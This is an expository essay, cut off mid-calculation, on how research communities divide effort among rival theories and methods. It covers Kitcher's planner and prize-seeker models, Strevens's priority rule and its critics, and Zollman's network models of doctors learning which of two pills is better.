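# One Research Funder or Many? Models of the Division of Cognitive Labor and Network Epistemology

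## What is the problem of dividing research effort?

The division of cognitive labor is the way members of a research community distribute themselves among rival theories, methods and projects. Philosophers of science and economists study it because even sensible, well-informed researchers can divide their effort badly, with everyone pursuing one approach and nobody pursuing the alternative that later proves right. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn raised the problem in 1977, and the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) formulated it mathematically. The practical question is whether the division should be decided by one funder with a coherent plan, several funders who disagree, or the researchers themselves.

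Kitcher begins with the chemistry of the 1780s. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe held the phlogiston theory, on which a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's "new chemistry" had replaced it. Suppose that just before noon on April 23, 1787 the evidence supported the phlogiston theory to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49, and that at noon Lavoisier performed an experiment that swapped the two figures. If every chemist works on whichever theory the evidence favors, they all work on the phlogiston theory that morning and, once the news has traveled, they all work on the new chemistry. Either way, nobody works on the less supported theory, although the evidence for the two is nearly equal.

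The date and figures are invented, and real chemists took about thirty years to change over. The story is meant to show what would happen if every chemist had the same good judgment. Kitcher then asks what a "philosopher-monarch" with full control of the scientific workforce would want. Such a ruler would not put every chemist on the same theory, because moving a few to the rival would barely reduce the crowded theory's chance of success and would protect the community if that theory turned out to be wrong. Kitcher calls the distribution of researchers that gives the whole community its best chance of success the community optimum, and his equations show when it requires dividing them between theories.

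The puzzle doesn't depend on the exact values 0.51 and 0.49. Kitcher points out that we could replace them with ranges, or widen the gap between them, and still want a minority to stay with the weaker theory. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could be large enough to move the continents, yet a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off with du Toit than without him, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable. A skeptic can reply that this example was chosen in hindsight, because Wegener's idea was later vindicated. But Kitcher says much the same of Joseph Priestley, who wrongly clung to phlogiston after nearly everybody else had abandoned it. In Kitcher's view, it did the community no harm to give the theory every last chance. The historical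 cases don't settle how many such holdouts a field can support, which depends on the resources they use.

### Believing a theory and pursuing it

Scientists can pursue a theory, spending their working hours extending it, testing it and repairing its faults, without believing it. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction between belief and pursuit in 1977. Every chemist in 1787 could therefore have believed the theory that was ahead while some of them worked on the other, and the community cares only about how the work is divided.

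Kitcher accepts the distinction between believing a theory and pursuing it, but denies that it removes the problem. A chemist who wants only to hold as many true beliefs as possible should believe the better-supported theory. It seems she should also work on that theory, since work on one that is probably false will probably lead to more false beliefs. If every chemist considers only her own beliefs, they will all work on the same theory.

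The presence of other chemists changes the answer. If five hundred colleagues already work on phlogiston, one more adds next to nothing, whereas the first person to take the new chemistry seriously may add a great deal. To act on this, a chemist needs a different aim, that the community should reach the truth, whoever gets there. Kitcher calls this an impersonal epistemic intention, as opposed to the personal one of reaching the truth oneself. People who hold it have to agree in advance that some of them may have to work on a theory they consider inferior. That requires a good deal of altruism, and Kitcher goes on to ask whether ambition could have the same effect.

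### Exploration and exploitation

Statisticians and economists describe the chemists' predicament more generally as a tradeoff between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means using the option that now looks best, and exploration means trying an option whose worth is unknown. A doctor choosing between two treatments can face the same tradeoff.

A doctor knows from long experience that treatment A cures half of all patients. Treatment B is new. It cures either 70% or 20%, and the doctor considers the two equally likely, so B's expected cure rate is 45%. With a single patient to treat, the doctor should use A. With a hundred patients, using A throughout yields about 50 cures. If the doctor instead gives B to the first ten and then switches to A unless at least five recover, there will be half a cure fewer, on average, among those ten. But the doctor learns with about 96% reliability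 which kind of treatment B is, and the expected total rises to nearly 58 cures. Such a trial increases the expected number of cures once there are sixteen patients or more. A trial can also be too long. A doctor who gives B to ninety of the hundred patients loses about four and a half cures on average and has only ten patients left who can benefit from the result.

Choices of this kind are called bandit problems, after the slot machine. The philosophers Wu and O'Connor (2022) survey the models of science based on them in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* Each scientist in these models tries one option at a time, sees whether it worked, and also learns from colleagues' results. Everybody therefore gains from exploration, but the scientist who tries the doubtful option risks a worse result. Every doctor in a town, for example, would prefer that another doctor run the trial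 of B. Wu and O'Connor report an argument by Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman (2015) that scientists left to themselves will therefore explore less than the community needs, which gives funding bodies a reason to pay for exploration. Wu and O'Connor also stress that scientists waste effort if they keep testing the worse option after they have enough evidence that it is worse.

An allocator is whoever decides which research people carry out. Foundations, grant panels and laboratory heads are allocators, and so is a researcher who picks her own problem. The simplest theory treats the allocator as a single decision-maker. The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1982), in *Rational Allocation of Resources to Scientific Research*, did so with Pakistan's research budget for 1966–67. He took the 56.6 million rupees that went to industrial, atomic and agricultural research, assumed that each field's return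 grows with the logarithm of its funding (so that each extra rupee brings less than the one before), and asked which split maximizes the expected total. Under these assumptions, the best split funds the fields in proportion to their productivity. But Suppes had no independent measure of productivity. He assumed that the actual budget was optimal and worked backward to weights of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, so the exercise can't show whether Pakistan spent its money well. The logarithm also guarantees that every field gets something, because it makes the first rupee worth more than any later one. Suppes noted that groups, not individuals, make nearly all science policy. He also thought that one of the best arguments against seeking a precise method at all was that the character of future results is unknown.

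### Planned science and self-governing science

Scientists argued about who should allocate research effort long before anyone modeled the problem. In Britain in the 1930s and 1940s, several prominent scientists, some of them Marxists, wanted society to steer research toward its needs and took Soviet science as their example. The physicist J. D. Bernal (1938), in *The Social Function of Science*, the essay that preceded his influential book of the same title, argued that science implies a "conscious control of the whole of social life". Michael Polanyi, a chemist at Manchester, opposed him. Márta Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, recounts that Polanyi had come home from the Soviet Union in 1935 dismayed at what state direction did to research. He helped found the Society for Freedom in Science to resist central planning, and its members had to affirm that university scientists should be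 free to choose their own problems (Society for Freedom in Science 1953). In his best-known statement of the case, *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle. Helpers finish it fastest when they work in sight of one another, each watching for the next piece that fits. If one person directs all the moves, the group does no better than that person would alone. Fehér objects that the analogy shows central direction to be unnecessary but leaves open whether it does harm. Polanyi's evidence of harm is mixed. The Soviet suppression of genetics was a disaster, but there the state dictated scientific conclusions, which is very different from a funder choosing projects. His British example is a Royal Society survey of neglected subjects in 1945–46, which produced vague lists that universities ignored. He treats it as proof that no central authority can improve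 on spontaneous growth, but the failure of one weak committee is little evidence for such a general claim.

### What "centralized" can mean

The two camps were closer than they sounded. Bernal described scientists as willing collaborators among whom "not orders, but advice, determine action". Polanyi, who opposed central direction, wanted a republic of science that is highly centralized in some respects. Its scientists see one another's results at once and defer to a common "scientific opinion", which governs appointments, journals and grants. Polanyi says it makes no difference whether the money comes from a few sources or many, so long as each of them follows that opinion. He recognized that the common opinion is sometimes mistaken and can then hold back original work everywhere. He thought the risk worth taking, because without a shared standard cranks and dabblers would swamp the journals.

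So "centralized" conflates how many parties decide, how much evidence they share, and how much their errors coincide.

The number of people who decide how to divide research effort does not determine how many approaches a community pursues. In the 1787 story, every chemist chooses for himself and they all choose the same approach, whereas the philosopher-monarch, deciding alone, divides them between two.

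How much evidence is shared depends on who sees whose results, and how soon. Two foundations can pool their evidence without merging by publishing their grant reports and reading each other's, while a single foundation fails to pool its evidence if its two departments keep their results from each other.

Errors coincide when several decision-makers make the same mistake because they rely on the same assumption, source or method. Suppose five funders each have a one-in-five chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject it about three times in ten thousand. If they all follow the same adviser's recommendation, all five will reject it one time in five, the same rate as a single funder. Sharing evidence tends to make errors coincide, because a misleading paper can mislead everyone who reads it. But people with the same training may share a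 blind spot without ever exchanging results, and colleagues with identical data can interpret it differently.

Each formal model varies one or two of these and holds the rest fixed. Kitcher compares a planner with self-interested scientists, but all of them know the same probabilities. Zollman's network models, which Wu and O'Connor discuss at length, keep one allocator per scientist and change only who hears from whom. We therefore cannot infer from a result about communication alone that there should be more funders, or from a result about the number of funders whether they should talk to one another.

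### Fields without a paradigm

Dividing research effort is harder in a young, or "preparadigmatic", field. The term goes back to Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gave historians a new image of science, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn*, with periods of "normal science" broken by changes of paradigm. A paradigm is, roughly, the shared achievements and standards by which members of a field judge which problems matter and what counts as solving one. *Maturing Scientific Communities*, a blog summary of Kuhn's account, describes a field that does not yet have a paradigm as a set of competing schools. Each gathers the facts it finds relevant, guided by ideas borrowed from elsewhere, until one school wins the others over. Optics was in this state until the end of the seventeenth century, when schools that drew on Epicurus, Aristotle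 and Plato still had separate theories of light and none was generally accepted.

The chemists in the 1787 story agree on how to weigh evidence, so they agree that the score is 0.51 to 0.49, but members of a preparadigmatic field may have no common score. Kitcher's general formulation allows for this by giving each scientist a personal view of the goal and a personal measure of merit. He then assumes a single goal and a single measure to keep the algebra manageable, remarking that the problem only gets more complicated otherwise. Polanyi writes that research stagnates and unsound reputations grow up where no sound and authoritative scientific opinion exists, so it is not clear what the independent benefactors in his remedy should follow there.

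The other difficulty is slow feedback. The doctor in the two-treatment example finds out within days whether a patient has recovered, but research can take decades to produce practical results. Polanyi recalls that in January 1945 someone on a BBC radio program asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical use the theory of relativity might have. The theory was forty years old, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi uses the story to argue against planners, but it applies equally to anyone, including a lone scientist, who hopes to choose projects by their practical results.

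Ambiguous results do as much damage as delayed ones. Suppose the doctor misjudges three outcomes in ten, in either direction. Treatment B then appears to cure 58% of patients if it is good and 38% if it is bad, and the doctor needs about eighty patients instead of ten to tell which it is as reliably as before. With only a hundred patients in total, a trial that long loses more cures than it gains, so the doctor has to run a shorter trial and accept a less reliable answer. Kitcher's main model excludes this problem by assuming that any answer a method delivers is "recognizably either correct or incorrect", though he concedes in a footnote that ingenuity can keep a false theory looking plausible.

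A well-known case from medicine shows what happens when the assumption fails. In the early twentieth century, researchers disagreed over whether acid or bacteria caused stomach ulcers. A flawed 1954 study by E. D. Palmer persuaded them that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the field settled on acid. According to Wu and O'Connor, that consensus held until the work of Robin Warren and Barry Marshall in 1983. The wrong answer had looked like a clear negative result, and because hardly anybody was still working on bacteria, new evidence was unlikely to emerge and correct it.

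## How would a well-informed planner divide the effort, and do prize-seekers do as well?

Kitcher's philosopher-monarch has an easier job than any real funder, because this planner knows how likely each approach is to succeed, how much difference each extra researcher would make, and what the whole community is trying to achieve. Even so, the best division of effort isn't obvious, and it depends heavily on the number of researchers.

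Kitcher works through the problem using the example of a "very important molecule" (VIM) whose structure many chemists want to find. Method I uses X-ray photographs to rule out possible bonding patterns. Method II uses tinker-toy models to guess the structure. Everybody agrees that a chemist working alone has a better chance with method I, so every chemist uses it. In Kitcher's story, only method II could have revealed the structure, so the chemists are still looking for it.

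### The planner's optimum

Kitcher gives each method a return function, the probability that the method succeeds as a function of how many people work on it. The probability is zero when nobody uses the method, rises with every recruit, and levels off at a ceiling that no amount of labor can raise. The simplest function he considers is

p_i(n) = p_i(1 − e^(−kn))

where p_i is the ceiling for method i, n is the number of people using it, and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. If k is 0.05, one person takes the method 5% of the way to its ceiling, fourteen take it halfway, and it needs 46 to get 90% of the way.

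Kitcher also assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of finding the structure is the sum of the two probabilities. If n of the N chemists use method I, the planner has to maximize

p1(1 − e^(−kn)) + p2(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

At the best split, one more chemist would add the same amount to either method, since otherwise it would pay to move somebody across. That means p1·e^(−kn) = p2·e^(−k(N − n)). Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the community optimum:

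n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k

If this number is N or more, everybody should use method I. Dividing the community therefore helps only when ln p1 − ln p2 is less than kN.

Suppose method I has a ceiling of 0.5, method II has a ceiling of 0.3, and k is 0.05. The logarithms of the ceilings differ by 0.51. With 100 chemists, kN is 5, so the planner assigns n = 5.51/0.1, or about 55, to method I and the other 45 to method II. Their chance of success is 0.47 + 0.27 = 0.74, compared with 0.50 if all 100 use method I. In that case, the hundredth chemist on method I adds only about 0.0002 to the chance of success, while the first chemist on method II would add 0.015, about 85 times as much.

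With ten chemists, kN is 0.5, just under the 0.51 needed to justify dividing them between the methods. All ten should use method I, which gives them a 0.20 chance of success. Method I is still so far from its maximum chance of success that the tenth chemist adds more there than a first chemist would add to method II.

Rearranging the formula shows that, at the optimum, method I has (ln p1 − ln p2)/k more people than method II, however large the community is. In this example the lead is about ten. The first eleven chemists all belong on method I, the twelfth belongs on method II, and later arrivals should join the two methods in roughly equal numbers. So a small field should concentrate on the more promising method and a large one should split almost evenly, even if the methods' prospects are the same in both. The exception is a small field whose methods are close in promise. If method II's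 ceiling were 0.45, the lead would shrink to two and ten chemists should split six and four, although this raises their chance of success only from 0.20, with everyone on method I, to 0.21.

The philosopher Marco Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, uses this result to mediate between Kuhn, who held that normal science needs a single paradigm, and Imre Lakatos, who held that rival research programs should always compete. On Kitcher's account, either can be right, depending on whether there are enough researchers to exhaust the better method.

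A planner with a large workforce also has a lot of room for error. With 100 chemists, any split between 40–60 and 70–30 comes within two percentage points of the best possible result. The planner loses much more by assigning no one to method II.

Kitcher admits that ruling out a double success is a "nontrivial" assumption, but says that dropping it leads to similar conclusions with more algebra. That holds in this example. If both methods can succeed independently, the best split moves to about 58 and 42, with a 0.61 chance of at least one success against 0.50 for method I alone. However, dividing the effort now becomes worthwhile at eighteen chemists instead of twelve.

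### What the prize does

Chemists who each want only to reach the truth themselves all pick method I, much as their predecessors in 1787 all picked one theory. This happens even if they first consider how many colleagues are using each method. A chemist who joins whichever method is more likely to find the answer picks method I, and her arrival makes that method look even better to the next chemist.

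Kitcher then imagines a neighboring country full of "ruthless egoists" who work on VIM because its discoverer will win a coveted prize. If a method succeeds, everybody using it has an equal chance of being the winner. Choosing a method is therefore like buying a ticket in a lottery that may or may not pay out, and a chemist's chance is the method's probability of success divided by the number of ticket holders. Someone on method I gains by switching when

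p2(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > p1(n)/n

If all hundred chemists use method I, each has about a 0.5% chance of the prize. The first to defect would have about 1.5%, so somebody defects, and others follow until 66 remain on method I and 34 have moved to method II. At that point everyone has a chance of about 0.7% and nobody gains by moving in either direction. Selfish chemists arrive at this split from any starting point. Their community finds the structure with probability 0.73, almost as good as the planner's 0.74. (Kitcher's own shortcut for the stable point, p1N/(p1 + p2), gives 62 or 63. It is accurate only when both methods have enough people to be near their ceilings.)

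The same two methods give these results for communities of other sizes:

| Chemists | Planner's split (method I–method II) | Planner's chance | Prize-seekers' split | Prize-seekers' chance | Chance if all use method I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10–0 | 0.20 | 10–0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 15–5 | 0.33 | 20–0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 30–20 | 0.58 | 38–12 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 55–45 | 0.74 | 66–34 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

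Prize-seekers crowd onto the stronger method because they compare each person's average chance of winning, while the planner compares how much one more person would add to the community's chance of success. A chemist who joins method I takes some of her chance of winning from the people already there, which is a gain for her but not for the community. With 12 to 23 chemists, the planner would put at least one on method II, but no prize-seeker would go there. Prize-seekers still do nearly as well as the planner in this example, since the loss in the community's chance of success is never much more than two percentage points.

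### Critical mass

That result depends on the first person to try a method achieving more than anyone who comes later. Kitcher doubts that this is always realistic. A method may need several people before it gets anywhere, because they have to build the apparatus or divide a long calculation between them. His alternative return function is S-shaped:

p_i(n) = p_i(3n² − 2n³/kN)/k²N² for n below kN, and p_i for larger n

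The letter k now stands for the fraction of the community that a method needs to reach its ceiling, so kN is a number of people. If kN is 30, one person takes the method only 0.3% of the way, fifteen take it halfway, and thirty take it all the way. Kitcher credits the philosopher Stephen Stich with the idea that extra people can even do harm, as when too many field observers disturb the animals they came to watch.

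Critical mass strengthens the case for concentrating a small workforce on one method. Suppose again that the ceilings are 0.5 and 0.3, and that each method needs 30 people to reach its ceiling. With 30 chemists, the chance of success is 0.50 if they all use method I, but 0.40 if they split evenly between the methods. With 45 chemists, the best split is 25 on method I and 20 on method II, which gives a chance of 0.69, though neither method reaches its ceiling. With 100 chemists, any split that puts at least 30 on each method reaches the maximum of 0.80.

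Prize-seekers can get stuck well below that maximum. When all hundred chemists are on method I, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize, and one who switched to method II alone would have only a 0.1% chance. So nobody switches, and the community's chance of success stays at 0.50. A split of 63 and 37 would be stable and raise that chance to 0.80, but the chemists can't reach it by switching one at a time.

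Kitcher blames this on the size of the community, but size matters partly because of how he wrote the function. He made the critical mass a fixed fraction of the community, so it grows as the community grows. If a method instead needed thirty people in a community of any size, a larger community would make defection easier, and once somewhat more than 500 chemists were crowded onto method I, even a lone defector would improve her chances. The problem arises when the critical mass is large relative to the crowding.

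Kitcher's remedy is for people to "jump ship together". He imagines laboratories as fiefdoms where graduate students have to follow when the director decides to switch. In the hundred-chemist example, if six people move together, each has a slightly better chance of the prize than before. Once seven have moved, nobody gains by going back and outsiders gain by joining, so the group grows by itself until the community is split 63 to 37. Kitcher concludes that some "local autocracy" can make a community more flexible.

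Racing for priority may create something like a critical mass. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2015), in *Scientific Collaboration*, model competing groups under assumptions deliberately unfavorable to teamwork. They find that small differences in efficiency can still produce large differences in success when only the first group to finish is rewarded, and that an extra member sometimes adds more than the previous one did.

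A funder who can pay for a whole group can do what the laboratory director does. In the example, method II needs thirty people, but the funder has to pay for only seven because the prize attracts the rest. A grant for three people has no lasting effect, since all three would do better to return to method I when the money runs out. This is an argument for making grants to neglected approaches big enough, and it doesn't require a single funder. Two foundations that can each support a group would do equally well, and so would seven tiny ones that agreed to back the same method.

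Kitcher leaves funders out, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman called odd. As Viola recounts, Goldman argued in 1999 that funding agencies are centralized, that modern science can hardly do without them, and that they can encourage diversity by paying for different methods. They can also reduce diversity. The European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate a brain on computers by building up from single neurons, as one of its two flagship research projects. In July 2014 almost eight hundred scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission to reconsider, partly because they feared the project would push out cognitive neuroscience, which starts from the brain's functions. By Viola's account, the Commission was in effect choosing between Kitcher's two methods for the whole field.

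### From methods to theories

The chemists of 1787 had to choose between theories, which is harder to model because a community can accept a false theory. Kitcher supposes that theory 1 is true with probability q1 and theory 2 with probability q2, where q1 + q2 = 1. If everybody works on theory 1, the community gains u1 if it is true and loses u1 if it is false, so the expected value is (q1 − q2)u1. If the community divides, it can reach what Kitcher calls a conclusive state, in which one theory has overcome its problems while the other has had a fair chance and failed. That is worth u2, which is less than u1 because only some of the chemists were developing the right theory. If neither theory wins, the payoff is zero.

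Suppose there are enough chemists to give both theories a full run, and that a true theory with a full run overcomes its problems with probability p. Dividing the community then has an expected value of p·u2, and it is better than concentrating when

p·u2 > (q1 − q2)u1

With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the right-hand side is 0.02·u1. If a true theory has an even chance of overcoming its problems and u2 is half of u1, the left-hand side is 0.25·u1, so the chemists should divide. They should do so as long as the better theory's probability is below 0.625. Ambitious chemists would also divide. If each wants to be remembered as an early champion of the winning theory, the stable split is in proportion to the probabilities, or 51 to 49. The model assumes that a theory which overcomes all its problems is true, an assumption Kitcher calls "very optimistic".

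### Paying only the first to succeed

Science has no prize for every discovery, but its priority rule works somewhat like one. Under this rule, which the sociologist Robert Merton documented in 1957, the first to make a discovery gets the credit and anyone who makes it later gets very little. This can seem unfair to a team that worked just as well and finished a week late. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens defends the rule as a way of allocating researchers among rival programs.

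Strevens compares the priority rule with other ways of handing out credit. One alternative rewards hard work or talent regardless of results, and another rewards every program according to its expected usefulness, even if a rival succeeds first. The priority rule gives credit only to the winning program, whose members share it according to their contributions. According to Felipe Romero's (2017) summary in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, scientists spread themselves over several programs under both the usefulness scheme and the priority rule, but the priority rule sends more of them to the stronger program. Strevens considers this more efficient in what he calls "winner-contributes-all" races, where the first success brings nearly all the benefit, as with discovering the structure of VIM.

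The running example shows both why he is right and how small the benefit is. If the methods have the first return function and succeed independently, and each chemist is rewarded in proportion to what she adds to her method's chance of success, the hundred chemists split 55–45 when every success earns credit. They split about 56–44 when only the first success earns credit and each method is equally likely to finish first if both succeed. The best split for a community that gains nothing from a second success is 58–42, so the priority rule moves people in the right direction. But even going from 55 to 58 raises the chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Nearly all of the gain, from 0.50 to 0.61, comes from any scheme under which people benefit from leaving a crowded method.

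The advantage disappears when later successes are also valuable. Strevens notes in a later paper that two cures for one disease may help partly different patients, so having both does more good than having either alone. If a second success were worth as much as the first, the best split would be 55–45, which is the split the chemists choose if every success earns credit.

### When the first success isn't reliable

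Romero argues that in much of experimental science the second success is valuable for a different reason, because the first may not be real. Scientists win priority when a journal publishes their paper, and peer reviewers check a study's methods without repeating the experiment, so a winner can take all the credit without having contributed anything. Romero cites a 2015 attempt to repeat published psychology experiments, in which about 39% of the findings held up. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark preclinical cancer studies and succeeded with 11% of them. Papers whose findings could not be repeated had about as many citations as papers whose findings held up.

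The rule also discourages others from checking a result. A successful replication isn't a new finding, and a failed one is hard to publish, because failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments that seemed to show extrasensory perception, and the leading journal in social psychology published them. Three laboratories then repeated one of his experiments and found no effect. The journal rejected their paper because of its policy against publishing direct replications. By Romero's count, such replications make up less than 1% of published findings in the social sciences.

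Romero thinks Strevens's assumption is reasonable for the cases Merton had in mind, such as historical discoveries in physics and mathematics, where a false claim is presumably easier to expose. His objection applies mainly to fields that rely on controlled experiments, where it is strong. It counts against leaving the division of labor to prize-seekers, because a planner or another allocator could assign some people to check results. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science but reforms can help* (2021) uses a model to suggest that adding start-up costs to a study, such as requiring researchers to register its plan in advance, may encourage better work.

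Funders can also support groups that don't race. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, describes the structural genomics groups, which try to determine the structures of as many human proteins as possible. These groups care less about priority than university laboratories do and never publish the vast majority of the structures they solve, so their situation is close to the VIM problem without the prize.

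### Who gets the credit

Strevens assumes that credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, reply that it often goes to whoever the community hears about first. The checkerboard model of racial segregation is named after Thomas Schelling, although James Sakoda had published a more general version earlier. Grete Hermann found the flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof about quantum mechanics in 1935, but few people noticed, and John Bell got the credit when he found it again in 1964.

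Rubin and Schneider simulate networks of 100 scientists in which newcomers prefer to link to people who already have many links. Two scientists make the same discovery at the same time. News spreads from each of them, and everyone else credits the one who is closer in the network. A scientist credited by two-thirds of the community wins the prestige, and well-connected scientists win more often. When the network includes a group that could barely enter the field in its early days, members of the established group win 42.3% of their contests against members of the newer group, lose 16.7%, and tie the rest. The disadvantage disappears if the newer group eventually makes up half of the field, but it can last indefinitely if that group stays at a tenth and people strongly prefer links to their own group.

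Rubin and Schneider then let newcomers choose between two research programs, based partly on how often people like themselves have recently won credit in each. The community starts at the model's best division, 70–30, but quickly drifts away because people go where they expect recognition. This weakens Strevens's claims that the priority rule is fair and that it steers scientists to the right division. The evidence that the drift hurts discovery is much weaker than the evidence of unfairness. They measure the drift by how many people move, and with their return functions a drift of twenty people lowers the chance of a discovery only from 0.922 to 0.917.

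Strevens later examined cases in which the priority rule works less well. *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) considers several reasons why a single program may attract far more researchers than it should. One reason, as Viola reports it, is that often nobody can measure objectively whether a young program is succeeding, so other scientists decide. They may underrate an unpopular program and cut off its funding before it can produce a result they would have to accept. Scientists who foresee this join the popular program. Joining a crowd means a smaller share of the credit, so Strevens thinks the priority rule slows herding but doesn't stop it.

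Herding is a more serious problem than the overcrowding in Kitcher's lottery. The egoists overcrowd method I slightly because they divide a prize that they value correctly. Herding scientists misjudge which program will win the prize, or know that their colleagues will misjudge it, so dividing the prize can't fully correct their crowding.

### Does the planner know enough?

Kitcher defends the assumption that everyone knows the probabilities as the same kind of idealization that philosophers make when they assign numbers to how well evidence supports a theory. He says real scientists have a rough sense of when a method is overcrowded or needs a critical mass. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg, whose criticisms Viola summarizes, object that scientists in these models also know where all their colleagues are working and choose from a ready-made list of projects.

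Mistakes about the probabilities matter less in a large community than in a small one. Suppose the planner of a hundred chemists mixes up the two ceilings and puts 55 people on the weaker method and 45 on the stronger. Their chance of success is 0.73 instead of 0.74. The same mistake in a community of ten, where everybody goes to the supposedly better method, lowers the chance from 0.20 to 0.12. If the ten chemists know that one ceiling is 0.5 and the other 0.3, but not which is which, they do best to split five and five. That gives them a 0.18 chance whichever method is better, whereas putting all ten on a method picked at random gives 0.16 on average. The advice that small fields should concentrate therefore holds only if they can tell which method is better.

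The assumption that scientists share a single goal is harder to drop. When their goals differ, Kitcher counts one division as an improvement over another only if it serves every goal better. Suppose half of the chemists would accept a structure for VIM only if it came from X-ray photographs. Moving from 100–0 to 55–45 raises the other half's chance of getting what they want from 0.50 to 0.74, but lowers the X-ray chemists' chance from 0.50 to 0.47. By Kitcher's definition this is not an improvement, and the planner has no best answer. Somebody has to decide whose goal counts for more, because the return functions cannot settle that.

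Kitcher also assumes that chemists lose nothing by changing methods, although he concedes that retraining makes it harder to move between fields. Goldman objected that workers with different skills may not be interchangeable. Viola estimates that a crystallographer might need only a few weeks to take up model-building, but learning a new kind of experimental work can take months. Some scientists never change methods. If switching reduces a chemist's chance of the prize by a fifth, the hundred prize-seekers stop moving at a 74–26 split instead of 66–34, and the group's chance of success falls from 0.73 to 0.71.

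If switching methods were harder, more people would stay with the one they started with. Viola concludes that it is easier to divide a community before its members specialize, by varying doctoral programs and hiring professors who are already committed to different methods. Those appointments affect later ones because, for example, a Copernican on a hiring committee is unlikely to choose a Ptolemaic astronomer.

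## Do communities that share less evidence explore better?

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is before they choose one, but real researchers have to find out by trying, and what they learn depends partly on whose results they see. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal modeled this learning in 1998, and Zollman brought their model into the philosophy of science in 2007. He found that a community whose members see fewer of one another's results is sometimes more likely to settle on the truth, although it takes longer. This finding, the Zollman effect, seems to favor separate laboratories and separate funders. But it holds only under certain conditions, and its implications for funders are weaker than they first appear.

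### One doctor and two pills

*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) models doctors who choose between two pills. They know that the old pill works for half of all patients, but they don't know whether the new pill works slightly more often or slightly less often. Each doctor has a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new pill is better. In every round she prescribes the pill she thinks is better, counts the recoveries, and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. She also updates on the results of the doctors she is connected to.

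Suppose the new pill works for either 55% or 45% of patients, and a doctor's belief that it is the better pill is 0.6. She expects it to work 51% of the time, so she prescribes it to ten patients. Only three recover. Exactly three recoveries in ten have a probability of 0.075 if the pill is good and 0.166 if it is bad, so her new belief is

(0.6 × 0.075) / (0.6 × 0.075 + 0.4 × 0.166) ≈ 0.40

She now expects the new pill to work 49% of the time and goes back to the old one. She learns nothing about the new pill from patients who take the old one, so her belief stays at 0.40 unless she hears about someone else's results. But her evidence was weak, since a pill that works for 55% of patients will help three or fewer out of ten about one time in ten.

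The opposite mistake corrects itself. A doctor who wrongly favors a bad new pill keeps prescribing it, sees poor results, and eventually stops. The only lasting mistake in this model is giving up too early on a better option.

### How one unlucky result spreads

Suppose six doctors sit in a circle. Anna and David believe the new pill is better and prescribe it to ten patients each, while the other four use the old one. Three of Anna's patients recover and five of David's. Five recoveries out of ten are equally likely whether the pill is good or bad, so David's result changes nobody's mind. The table shows what each doctor believes afterward if everyone sees every result (a complete network) and if the doctors see only their own results and those of their two neighbors (a ring).

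| Doctor, in seating order | Belief at the start | Complete network | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Clara | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| David | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Emma | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Felix | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the complete network, Anna's bad luck has lowered everyone's belief in the new pill below one half. Nobody prescribes it again, so the community gets no new evidence and never returns to the pill, even if it is better. In the ring, David never hears about Anna's patients and keeps prescribing it. If seven of his next ten patients recover, Emma's belief rises from 0.45 to 0.65. She starts prescribing the new pill too, and her results reach Felix. Good results also spread slowly around a ring, so rings take longer.

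### What Zollman found

Bala and Goyal had already proved something similar for an infinitely long line of people who each see only their immediate neighbors' results. Under mild assumptions, the community always finds the better option. If they added a "royal family" whose results everyone could see, the community could settle on the worse option, because unlucky results from the family misled everyone at once. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman asked whether this also happens in small groups, and whether the cause is unequal attention or the number of connections.

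Zollman compared a ring, a wheel (a ring plus one member connected to everybody) and a complete network, in a model where the new option is better and starting beliefs are random. In 10,000 runs at each size he tried, up to about a dozen members, the ring succeeded most often, the wheel came second and the complete network succeeded least often. Unequal attention can't be the main problem, because the complete network connects everyone equally and did worse than the wheel. He then tested every possible network of three to six people. The best predictor of failure was having a high share of the possible connections in place, and inequality between members made no difference.

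The size of the effect depends on the settings. When ten researchers each run 1,000 trials per round, and the new treatment works 50.1% of the time compared with 50% for the old one, they find the truth in about 97% of runs if they are connected in a ring and about 89% if they are connected in a complete network.

A short calculation shows where the 89% comes from. Suppose a researcher with belief b keeps testing until her belief either falls to one half or approaches 1. Her current belief is also her best forecast of her later belief, so if q is the chance that it approaches 1, then

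b = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.5

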